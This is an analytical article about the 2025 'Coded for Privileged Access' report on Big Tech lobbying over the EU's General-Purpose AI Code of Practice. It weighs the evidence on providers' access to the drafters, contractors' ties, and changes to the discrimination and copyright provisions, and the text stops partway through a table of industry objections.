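# "Coded for Privileged Access": the 2025 report on Big Tech and the EU's AI Code of Practice

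## The Code of Practice and the report on its drafting

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's binding law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, in a process organised by the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. On 30 April 2025, between the third draft and the final text, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of that process. The report argues that the largest technology companies had better access to the drafters than anyone else and had used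 it to weaken the text.

### Duties of model providers

Much of the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, but one chapter covers providers of general-purpose models. A provider is a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic), according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

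Article 53 applies to all of these companies. Its official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, contains four main duties:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give firms that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
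- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting the opt-outs with which rights holders reserve their works;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models escape the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes this as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, is narrower because it requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. But it covers more kinds of harm, including actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on fundamental rights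 and "society as a whole", as well as on public health, safety and security. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold the Commission is now reviewing.

The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

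These provisions do not tell engineers or company lawyers how to comply in practice. They do not define "sufficiently detailed", Article 55 does not list the risks a company must test for, and Article 53 does not specify how thoroughly a company must check the copyright status of a dataset it obtained from someone else. The Code was meant to settle these questions, and the two groups' complaint is largely about how it did so.

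### The legal role of the Code

Article 56 gives the AI Office the job of encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, a code should cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including the "type and nature" of the systemic risks and the measures for assessing and managing them.

The choice of a voluntary code goes back to a political dispute. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and its proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. When Parliament and the member states moved to add some, France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023 to untested binding rules and suggested codes of conduct in the meantime. Negotiators then added codes of practice to the law during the closed final talks. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl consider this a defeat. They say a 36-hour session in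 December 2023 left most binding obligations "severely watered down" and moved important safeguards into a voluntary code. A more sympathetic explanation is that experts can revise a code much faster than legislators can amend a regulation. Under Article 53, codes are a stopgap, usable until a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request) is available. The two accounts are compatible, because combining broad duties with a code is a reasonable way to regulate a fast-moving technology, but it also postpones the argument over what the duties mean until the drafting of the code.

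The Code "is no formal EU law", according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, and the Commission did not draft it. A company that refuses to sign must still meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Signing gives a company a ready-made way to demonstrate compliance, while one that stays out must devise its own "alternative adequate means of compliance" and defend them to the Commission. However, adherence to a code is only evidence that a company conforms to the law, whereas compliance with a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that it does.

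The practical incentives to sign are probably stronger than the legal ones. The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and focus on whether they keep their commitments; companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. It also considers commitments under a code when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, a legal analysis of the Code's policy choices. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* described the message to companies as a choice between a list of good guys and a list of bad guys. The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them started a year later.

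When the two groups were writing, the Commission could also give an approved code "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under a law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, has since replaced the relevant paragraph with one that omits this power. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

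All this gave the companies some leverage before any lobbying began, because a voluntary code that the main providers refuse to sign is of little use to the Commission. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. An unnamed civil society representative told the groups that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke". The Commission had leverage too, because Article 56 allowed it to impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, and the companies might not have liked those rules any better.

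### Who wrote the Code, and when

Article 56 gives model providers a different role from other interested parties. The AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society organisations, academics and other interested parties "may support the process". But the article's next paragraph requires the AI Office to aim for codes that take due account of the interests of all interested parties, "including affected persons". Both provisions are relevant to any judgement about unequal access.

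The AI Office opened the process to anyone who met its conditions. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening plenary, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a description of the process as it stood in late March 2025. They included model providers, firms that build on the models, rights holders, campaigners and academics. The plenary divided into four working groups, whose subjects were:

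1. transparency and copyright;
2. the identification and assessment of systemic risks;
3. technical measures to reduce those risks;
4. risk management and governance inside the companies.

Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led the groups and wrote the text. The AI Office picked them as independent experts and did not pay them for the role. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and only the two in charge of copyright were lawyers. In each round, the chairs were supposed to publish a draft and revise it after participants had discussed it in online meetings and commented in writing. Model providers also had dedicated workshops with the chairs, which are central to the report's complaint about access. Member states' representatives followed the work through the AI Board, their joint body under the Act.

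| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office calls for participants |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary |
| 23 October 2024 | First provider workshop |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 30 April 2025 | *Coded for Privileged Access* appears |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline in the AI Act |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
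| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers start to apply |

The law allowed nine months for drawing up the Code, but it took more than eleven. The delay was widely known by the end of April. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported an email in which the AI Office told stakeholders to expect the final text "ahead of August 2025".

It is hard to tell who was responsible for any particular sentence in the Code. The chairs put their names to the drafts and were free to adopt rules that many participants disliked. But the AI Office had chosen the chairs, ran the meetings and gave legal advice throughout, and the finished Code would need both an official assessment and willing signatories. A change between two drafts might therefore reflect a company's argument, a legal objection from the Commission, or a change of mind by the chairs themselves.

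### The two campaign groups

Corporate Europe Observatory (the Observatory) is a Brussels organisation that says it exists to "expose and challenge the disproportionate influence" of corporations and their lobbyists on EU policy. LobbyControl does similar work from Germany. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, calls both of them non-profit campaign groups. Bram Vranken, the Observatory researcher who spoke for the 2025 report in the press, argues in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that the EU should restrict lobbying by large technology companies where the public interest is at stake, much as health officials eventually shut out the cigarette companies.

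The Observatory had followed the AI Act for years by then. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine: Big Tech's covert defanging of Europe's AI Act* (Schyns, 2023) described the companies' lobbying while the law was still under negotiation. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), published that November, drew on internal documents and lobbying data to argue that technology companies had enjoyed disproportionate access to officials that year and had "largely succeeded" in keeping requirements for foundation models (roughly, what the Act now calls general-purpose models) out of the law. That verdict looks premature, because negotiators reached a deal the following month and the resulting Act does impose requirements on providers of such models, though weaker ones than the Observatory wanted.

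Corporate Europe Observatory had also criticised the Code's drafting before its investigation came out. In a press release for *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), its January study of AI standards, it complained of "significant input from Big Tech companies". None of this makes the 2025 evidence false, but people with a settled opinion selected it, so the parts that an outsider can check deserve more weight than the parts that depend on the groups' own summary.

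### The report's thesis and sources

The report's central claim is that the companies enjoyed "structural advantages" from early on and "successfully lobbied for a much weaker Code than could have been". This combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is about procedure, specifically who could talk to the chairs and how. The second is about the text, which the groups say became weaker, above all between the second draft and the third. The third, that lobbying caused the weakening, is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing the Code with the one that would have been written without the lobbying.

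The groups rely mainly on interviews for their account of the procedure. They quote six interviewees by name: Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation; Nicole Pfister Fetz and Nina George of the European Writers' Council; Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain; Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk; and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted about conflicts of interest. Others spoke anonymously, including a source at an AI governance non-profit. The named interviewees include no one from a model provider or the AI Office, and none of the chairs. The groups say they asked the Commission, the AI Office and the outside consultants for comment, but they mention no such request to Google, Microsoft or Meta. The Commission had not answered by publication, but its spokesperson Thomas Regnier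 afterwards denied to Kroet that anyone had received "structural favouring".

Public records support the separate charge that the consultancies helping the AI Office had business ties to model providers. The groups cite company announcements, a think tank's list of corporate members and the terms of the Commission's contract, most of which a reader can look up. It is harder to check what the consultancies did for the AI Office, because the lead firm, Wavestone, declined to say and the description of their tasks comes from unnamed insiders.

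The report bases its case for influence on lobby papers, the written positions that companies and trade associations send to officials. The groups saw confidential papers that Microsoft and Google had submitted to member states, another from Meta, and a document that the employers' federation Business Europe had sent to a Swedish ministry. They compared the companies' demands with successive drafts of the code. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* applies the same method to the Commission's later plans to simplify digital law.

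Anyone can check the drafts used in that comparison, because the Commission published all three. But readers have to rely on the groups to have quoted the confidential papers fairly and to have mentioned any important demands that the drafters rejected. If rejected demands were left out, readers can't tell whether a lobbyist got most of the changes it asked for or only a few.

The named interviewees' statements are easier to check, since they can contradict the groups in public if misquoted. The European Writers' Council instead confirmed its criticism in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), published on the same day as the report, which called the procedures "flawed and AI-industry favoring". This confirms the council's opinion, but it is hardly a second, independent source.

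A further check comes from Alexander Peukert, a Frankfurt law professor and one of the two copyright chairs, who put his appointments online. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* dates his conversations with OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as with the German press agency and a confederation of music publishers. The entries are a few words long ("Discussed 2nd draft" is typical) and do not record what anyone asked for. The chairs cannot readily say more, because they all signed a confidentiality declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting before 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

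## What interviews and public records show about access

The workshops for model providers are the easiest part of the two groups' complaint to verify, because the European AI Office announced them before drafting of the Code began. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) offered providers "dedicated workshops" with the chairs in each drafting round, in addition to the meetings open to everyone, explaining that providers were the Code's "main addressees". The evidence on how other participants fared comes mainly from the groups' interviews, though official dates and announcements confirm some of it.

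### Two routes to the chairs

The two routes already had different requirements at the application stage. A model provider had to show that it operated in the EU or had taken genuine steps towards doing so. A civil society group had to be present in the EU, show a legitimate interest, and represent a wider group of people affected by the Code. An American human rights organisation without a European office was therefore ineligible, even though an American company still preparing to enter the European market could qualify. Applications closed on 25 August 2024, less than four weeks after they opened.

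Providers and civil society groups could both answer a written consultation, which drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). On 23 October, the providers also had a workshop with the chairs, but civil society groups had no equivalent meeting. The Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) called such workshops "crucial" because providers could talk "directly" with the chairs, who would ask questions based, for instance, on the companies' consultation answers. Providers could therefore explain and defend their positions three weeks before the first draft.

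Each draft then started a new round of meetings and comments. The dates below, some of which are planned dates, come from the European Commission's timeline of March 2025 and its announcements of the drafts: *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

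| Draft | Publication | Working group meetings | Deadline for written comments | Provider workshops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | week of 18 November | 28 November | before the second draft |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 13–17 January 2025 | 15 January | week of 20 January |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | week of 17 March | 30 March | week of 24 March |

The dates support the complaint about short notice. The working groups began discussing the first draft four days after it appeared, and two of the five meetings on the second draft, including the one on copyright, took place after the deadline for written comments. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about a "rushed procedure". "Coded for Privileged Access" also says the third draft came nearly a month late, without explanation. The Commission had promised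 it for the week of 17 February, so the delay was closer to three weeks.

The companies had the same deadlines for written comments as civil society organisations, but far more staff to meet them. "Coded for Privileged Access" cites a source at an AI governance non-profit who said that large technology firms have bigger policy teams than all the civil society organisations combined, while many of those organisations relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. In January, after written comments had closed, the providers met the chairs again and could respond to the discussion so far.

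The meetings open to everyone were large and tightly controlled. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, participants had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions, although unnamed sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or submit comments during the meeting. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 said there was no chat, only emojis to approve or disapprove of what a speaker had said.

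In its announcement of the second draft, the Commission made the November meetings sound more open, saying that participants could give "verbal feedback", put questions to the chairs and answer polls. Both accounts can be true, because the groups also mention speaking slots, for which people had to apply in advance, sometimes before they had seen the document under discussion. A civil society group could therefore get a few minutes to speak, but it apparently could not respond when a chair gave an unsatisfactory answer, and the chance to respond is a large part of what a company gets from a workshop.

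Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wanted to find allies among the other participants. She asked for a full list of individual participants but did not receive one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. The AI Office had said in its call only that it "might" publish participants' names, so it had not broken a promise.

The European Commission had promised minutes of the provider workshops. The call said the AI Office would make the workshops transparent, for example by giving minutes to all participants. The Commission repeated the commitment in October and wrote in December that minutes "were taken and will be shared". At the end of April, the groups' sources said participants had still not received them. These sources are anonymous, but any of several hundred participants could have contradicted them. For its next AI code, on labelling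 AI-generated content, the Commission published working group minutes and a participant list, so there was no practical obstacle to publishing either.

The missing minutes seem a more serious failing than the workshops themselves. Civil society groups could at least have answered the companies' arguments in writing if they had been given a summary, but they had to guess what the companies had said from the changes in the next draft.

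Civil society groups eventually got their own workshop, which they had long requested. On 11 March, alongside the third draft, the Commission announced that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations and downstream industry (firms that build products on the models) to additional workshops. By then there had already been three rounds of provider workshops, and a fourth was due. Van der Geest said the organisers told the civil society groups at their workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

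### How many people took part

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Corporate Europe Observatory replies that the numbers support this only on a superficial reading.

The groups report that over 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the provider workshops, which implies slightly more than 30 invitees. That leaves about 350 approved organisations without access to these workshops, matching the groups' figure. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and European developers such as Mistral AI. It covers only invitations, so it doesn't show who attended or how much they said.

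Official totals are higher because they mostly count people. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) gives nearly 1,000 stakeholders for the whole process, about as many as attended the opening plenary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives "over 1,000", while the Commission's questions and answers on the final Code give "over 1 400 participants", more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. An organisation could send several people, and academics took part as individuals, so 400 organisations and 1,000 people are compatible. The rise to 1,400 is harder to explain, because both that figure and the "around 1000" in the announcement of the third draft include member states. The Commission does not say how many of the 40 workshops were for providers.

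Google's complaint is numerically correct, since roughly 30 companies faced 350 other organisations. Being outnumbered may have been a disadvantage in the open meetings, where votes decided which questions the chairs answered and a small bloc could easily lose. But it mattered much less in the written comments, which the chairs could weigh as they liked, and not at all in the workshops, where the providers met the chairs without the other organisations.

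### The Commission's denial

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that everyone involved had "the same opportunity" to take part, and through "the same channels". Taken literally, this is wrong. The AI Office described the provider workshops in its call as additional to the plenary, and the Commission's website still did so in March 2025. Regnier may have meant that the shared channels worked the same way for everyone, or that all providers had equal access to the workshops. Either could be true without answering the complaint that one group had an extra channel. He also said that nobody received "structural favouring", which is a matter of judgement because it depends on whether the extra channel was justified.

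There is a good case for consulting regulated companies separately. They know how they train and test their models and what a given measure would cost. Commitments that engineers can't carry out don't protect anyone, and the chairs were more likely to identify them in a long technical discussion than in a meeting with hundreds of people on mute. The Code also needed the companies' signatures, and the AI Act gives providers a larger role than other parties.

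Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain similarly told the groups that the format "could be seen as a compromise", because the AI Office had included civil society, which the Act did not require, and had given model providers direct access in return. On this view, the Code's drafting should be compared with a process in which companies and officials write the rules alone, and by that standard it was unusually open.

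This argument justifies holding workshops with providers, but not withholding the minutes or waiting until the last round to offer civil society a workshop. It is also weaker for copyright than for model testing. Companies know things about testing that few outsiders know, but authors and publishers are the other party in disputes over the use of books and music, and they know at least as much about their side.

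Alexander Peukert, one of the copyright chairs, put his appointments online, and they show a third channel of access, individual meetings. Goethe University Frankfurt's list has nine meetings with eight AI developers between January and May 2025, including two with OpenAI. It also has five with rights holders or their associations, among them the photo agency Getty Images and a body representing scientific publishers, and one with a civil society group, the Open Future Foundation. Two other entries name nobody. Both sides of the copyright dispute had access to this channel, which is a point in the Commission's favour, though developers used it more. The list does not record who asked for each meeting or whether Peukert turned anyone down, and he was one of thirteen chairs.

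### A withdrawal, and a claim about the final text

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, left the process on 2 April 2025. It cited the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said "We have not been heard" and complained that the Code had no concrete provision against the dangers of AI to reliable information, as De La Feld (2025) reported in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*.

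The withdrawal is weak evidence about access, although it shows how strongly one participant objected. Bruttin complained mostly about the content of the third draft, and an organisation can get a fair hearing and still lose the argument. Leaving also meant giving up relatively little by then, since written comments on the last public draft had closed three days earlier. Other groups considered leaving but stayed. One anonymous representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that continued participation let the organisers "rubber stamp" the process, but that the minimum standards might fall further if civil society was absent.

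Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more specific allegation on 30 June, ten days before publication of the final Code. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that a few leading US companies, which they did not name, had benefited from bilateral meetings and from "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Both are well placed to hear about such arrangements. Paul Nemitz was a director at the Commission until he retired that year, and Amin Oueslati works on the AI Act at The Future Society, a think tank.

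Other sources give some support to part of this. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that in July several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament on late changes when "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft". A timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) also appears to place another provider workshop on 2 July, the day before the closing event. WITNESS, a civil society group that otherwise found progress in the final text, criticised a "closed-doors process conducted with industry" in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

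But "exclusive" goes too far. The parliamentarians wrote of most providers, which would include European ones, and they were relying on reports. According to his list, Peukert also discussed the "final version" with the governments of Germany, Italy and Finland on 25 and 27 June. Most likely, providers and governments saw a late text while Parliament and civil society did not. That is still unequal access, and it came when those left out had no further round of comments.

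### The contractors

The groups' other charge about procedure concerns the firms that helped the AI Office run it. The Commission gave this work to a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, under a framework contract from 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to model providers:

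- Wavestone announced in 2023 that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It received a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, when it was already working on the Code. It also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business.
- Accenture bought Intellera in April 2024. In early 2025 Accenture described itself as "a key partner" to companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
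- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year, and in return got access to task forces on EU policy and "input on CEPS research priorities".

An earlier press report said that Wavestone had no model providers among its clients. That may be technically correct, because Wavestone installs Microsoft's software for French companies and can count those companies, not Microsoft, as its clients. But its income from this work depends partly on its relationship with Microsoft.

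How much the ties matter depends on what the contractors did. Before the drafting began, *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that consultants would be "managing the drafting process". Four weeks later, the AI Office's call described their tasks as "logistical and administrative", but its examples included "consolidating inputs". Insiders interviewed by the groups similarly said that the consortium handled communications, prepared meetings by collecting questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments that would feed into the drafting.

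A bias could have had an effect through the summaries of submissions. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone and had about three weeks between the comment deadline and the second draft, so they may well have relied on summaries for many of them. A summary that gave one objection a paragraph and another a line could have shifted the chairs' attention without anyone noticing. However, the groups present no example of a slanted summary and no evidence that the contractors wrote any of the Code.

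It is unclear whether the contractors stood to gain more from weaker or stricter rules. The groups argue that consultancies are unlikely to give advice that hurts their own clients. But Wavestone also advised companies on complying with the AI Act, and stricter rules can bring more business to firms that sell compliance advice.

Under the Financial Regulation, which governs EU spending, the Commission should reject a contractor, even without proof of bias, if it has a conflicting interest that "can affect or risk" its capacity to do the work independently, impartially and objectively. The framework contract also required contractors to prevent conflicts of interest, and the Commission asked bidders to declare any.

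A risk is therefore enough, but someone has to assess whether a particular tie creates one. Christoph Demmke, the professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants, and that having ties "does not necessarily and automatically mean they have a conflict of interest." But he thought these ties could compromise the contractors, and that the arrangement, while "not illegal", might be politically and democratically problematic. He thought the important questions were whether the consortium had declared its ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or checked for itself. Neither the Commission nor the contractors gave the groups an answer to either question.

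### The complaint to the Ombudsman

The groups then turned to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions but cannot force them to act. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) and Kroet reported that the groups would file a complaint on 4 June 2025. In it, the groups argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI, and that the Commission should reject any consultancy with a "vested commercial interest". This standard is stricter than Demmke's because the interest alone would disqualify a consultancy.

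Earlier cases suggest that the Ombudsman concentrates on how carefully the Commission checked for conflicts of interest. In 2020 Anjinho's predecessor, Emily O'Reilly, found that the Commission should have been more careful before hiring the asset manager BlackRock for a study on banking supervision, as Agence Europe reported in *Commission should have been "more vigilant" in the 'BlackRock' case*. In a case about a consultancy's study of merger policy, the Commission ended the contract during the inquiry because people might see the result as biased, according to the European Ombudsman (2023). But when a complainant objected to an anti-smoking network's part in a consortium working on tobacco policy, the European Ombudsman inspected the documents and accepted the Commission's assessment that there was no conflict. The outcome of the complaint about the Code would probably depend on whether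 the Commission has a similar assessment on file for Wavestone and its partners.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of an inquiry or a decision on the groups' complaint. Anjinho listed three ongoing inquiries into AI in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. None concerned the contractors, and the one about the Code deals with energy data and arose from a different complaint. She may have closed the groups' complaint without an inquiry, or the groups may never have filed it, since both press reports describe it as planned.

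## What the lobby papers and drafts show about influence

The two groups' evidence of influence depends on whether the third draft of the Code (March 2025) granted what companies had asked for in their papers on the second (December 2024). Many of the complaints the groups quote are too general to match to a particular change in the text. In a confidential paper seen by Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", while Microsoft and Google told member states that its requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act". The argument therefore depends on a few specific requests about discrimination and copyright.

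### Discrimination

Every draft listed systemic risks that all providers of the most advanced models would have to assess, whatever they thought of their own model. In the first draft, the chairs listed six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over autonomous models, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) cut the list of systemic risks to five but kept discrimination. The chairs gave the example of illegal discrimination against large numbers of people by models in high-stakes automated decision systems. A separate list of "additional risks for consideration" included privacy infringements, child sexual abuse material and harm to the environment. Companies only had to consider these when looking for further systemic risks.

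Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical wording according to Corporate Europe Observatory, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk category. The chairs then made roughly that change. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025) has four risks on its mandatory list and gives "risk to non-discrimination" only as an example of "other types of risks for potential consideration".

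A company still had to assess the risk of discrimination under two conditions: it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose this systemic risk, and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model, meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The second condition is hard to meet. If a model ranks job applicants unfairly because of skewed training data, a much weaker model might do the same, so a company could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 also objected to the first condition, because providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Providers did have to document their selection of risks in a report to the AI Office, so officials could have challenged it.

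Even a company that selected discrimination as a risk to assess would have had less to do under the third draft than under the second. The second draft required it to define an unacceptable level for each risk it identified. The third required this only for the four risks on the mandatory list.

The two groups correctly date the change to the third draft. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre think tank, write that the second draft had already labelled large-scale discrimination as optional, but it had not. The date matters because a change made in the second draft, in December, could not have been a response to papers criticising that draft. The first draft already had a looser version of the two-tier list, under which companies "may identify further systemic risks", such as privacy infringements or major accidents,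 although both publications present the list as new in the second draft.

The identical wording shows that the Google and Microsoft papers had a common origin. One company may have copied from the other, or both may have used text from a trade association or law firm. The groups reasonably conclude that the two competitors coordinated their positions in detail, but coordination is normal in lobbying and doesn't show what persuaded the chairs. The papers also went to member states. Governments could have passed the request on through the AI Board, and the companies could have raised it themselves in the provider workshops, but the groups document neither.

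### Copyright

In its paper for a Swedish ministry, Business Europe called copyright the "make or break" chapter, because it concerned "the data collection practices that power these models". A source at an AI governance non-profit told the groups that the industry had also resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

The groups' two main examples of concessions are checks on datasets obtained from others and a ban on infringing uses of a model. The table compares the second draft with Peukert and Castets-Renard's copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The table also includes a related measure on overfitting, which here means memorising works closely enough to reproduce them.

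| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party datasets | "undertaking a copyright due diligence", with "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to obtain and examine assurances | "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about whether web crawlers obeyed robots.txt |
| Infringing uses | "prohibiting copyright-infringing uses of their model" in the terms of use | "prohibit copyright-infringing uses of a model" in the terms of use, except for open-source models |
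| Memorised works | "best efforts to prevent an overfitting" | "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk" of memorisation that leads to repeated infringing output |

The groups are right that the chairs made a concession on datasets, but they describe it poorly. Corporate Europe Observatory presents it as a shift from due diligence to "reasonable efforts", although the heading of the second draft's measure already used that phrase. The bigger change was in what companies had to find out. Under the second draft, a company acquiring a private dataset had to seek assurances about the copyright status of its contents, lawful access to them and compliance with the limits of copyright exceptions. It then had to examine whether the assurances were plausible and, if they were insufficient, assess the dataset from its description and random samples. Under the third draft, it only had to ask whether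 the crawlers that collected the material had followed robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should avoid. Looking at the supplier's website could be enough.

Corporate Europe Observatory found at least two of its own books in LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama 3 model. It cites the campaign group Open Future, which said the third draft would leave the downloading of pirated books outside the Code. The draft's text supports this reading, because the commitment to avoid piracy sites applied to web crawling, and no one could tell from an answer about robots.txt whether a book in a downloaded collection was pirated.

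The groups' other example is wrong, because the prohibition on infringing uses survived. They say it became a commitment to make reasonable efforts against infringing output. Peukert and Castets-Renard explain in their introductory note that they combined two measures, and the groups seem to have compared the old rule on uses with the new rule on memorisation. There were concessions here too: the exemption for open-source models and the change from "best" to "reasonable" efforts against memorisation.

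Smaller changes fit the groups' broader claim that obligations turned into encouragements. For example, the third draft only encouraged signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, which had previously been required. The European Commission said the section kept core measures of the second draft "in a simplified and clearer form", but that claim is hard to accept for the dataset check.

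However, the detailed dataset check first appeared in the second draft, in December. The first draft required "reasonable copyright due diligence" and only encouraged companies to ask suppliers how they had handled rights holders' opt-outs. On this point the third draft was closer to the first than to the second, so a comparison that starts with the second draft makes the decline look steadier than it was.

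Google and Microsoft objected that the second draft's measures would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law". A rights holder who sues must normally prove the infringement, and the Code doesn't change that. The companies did have a point, because the draft would have required them to document their checks, and those records could help someone suing them.

The writers replied that the existing burden was unfair because only the companies know what they copied. "They never asked, and now we have to prove they used it," said Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council. Her colleague Nina George said that without a title-by-title list of works, authors could not file complaints or check whether companies respected their opt-outs. None of the three drafts required such a list in its copyright section, so the third draft's lack of one was not a concession to the lobbyists.

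### Demands that failed

Corporate Europe Observatory mentions no specific request that the chairs refused, which leaves the companies' overall success rate unknown.

The German parliament's lobby register contains *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper on the second draft. Comparing the paper's objections with what the chairs did next is a partial test of whether industry influenced the code.

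| Objection to the second draft | Outcome in the third draft |
|---|---|
| Performance indicators set "perverse incentives" | The chairs removed them |
| Six-monthly reports take staff away from core work | Flexible triggers replaced the fixed six-month cycle for re-evaluating models |
| Duties to publish information are excessive | Publication only where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
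| The risk list should cover risks that developers can mitigate in the model | Discrimination left the mandatory list, but manipulation stayed |
| Copyright rules may apply outside the EU | The copyright recitals no longer said the duty applied wherever training took place |
| Third-party risk assessments should not be mandatory | The chairs strengthened them |

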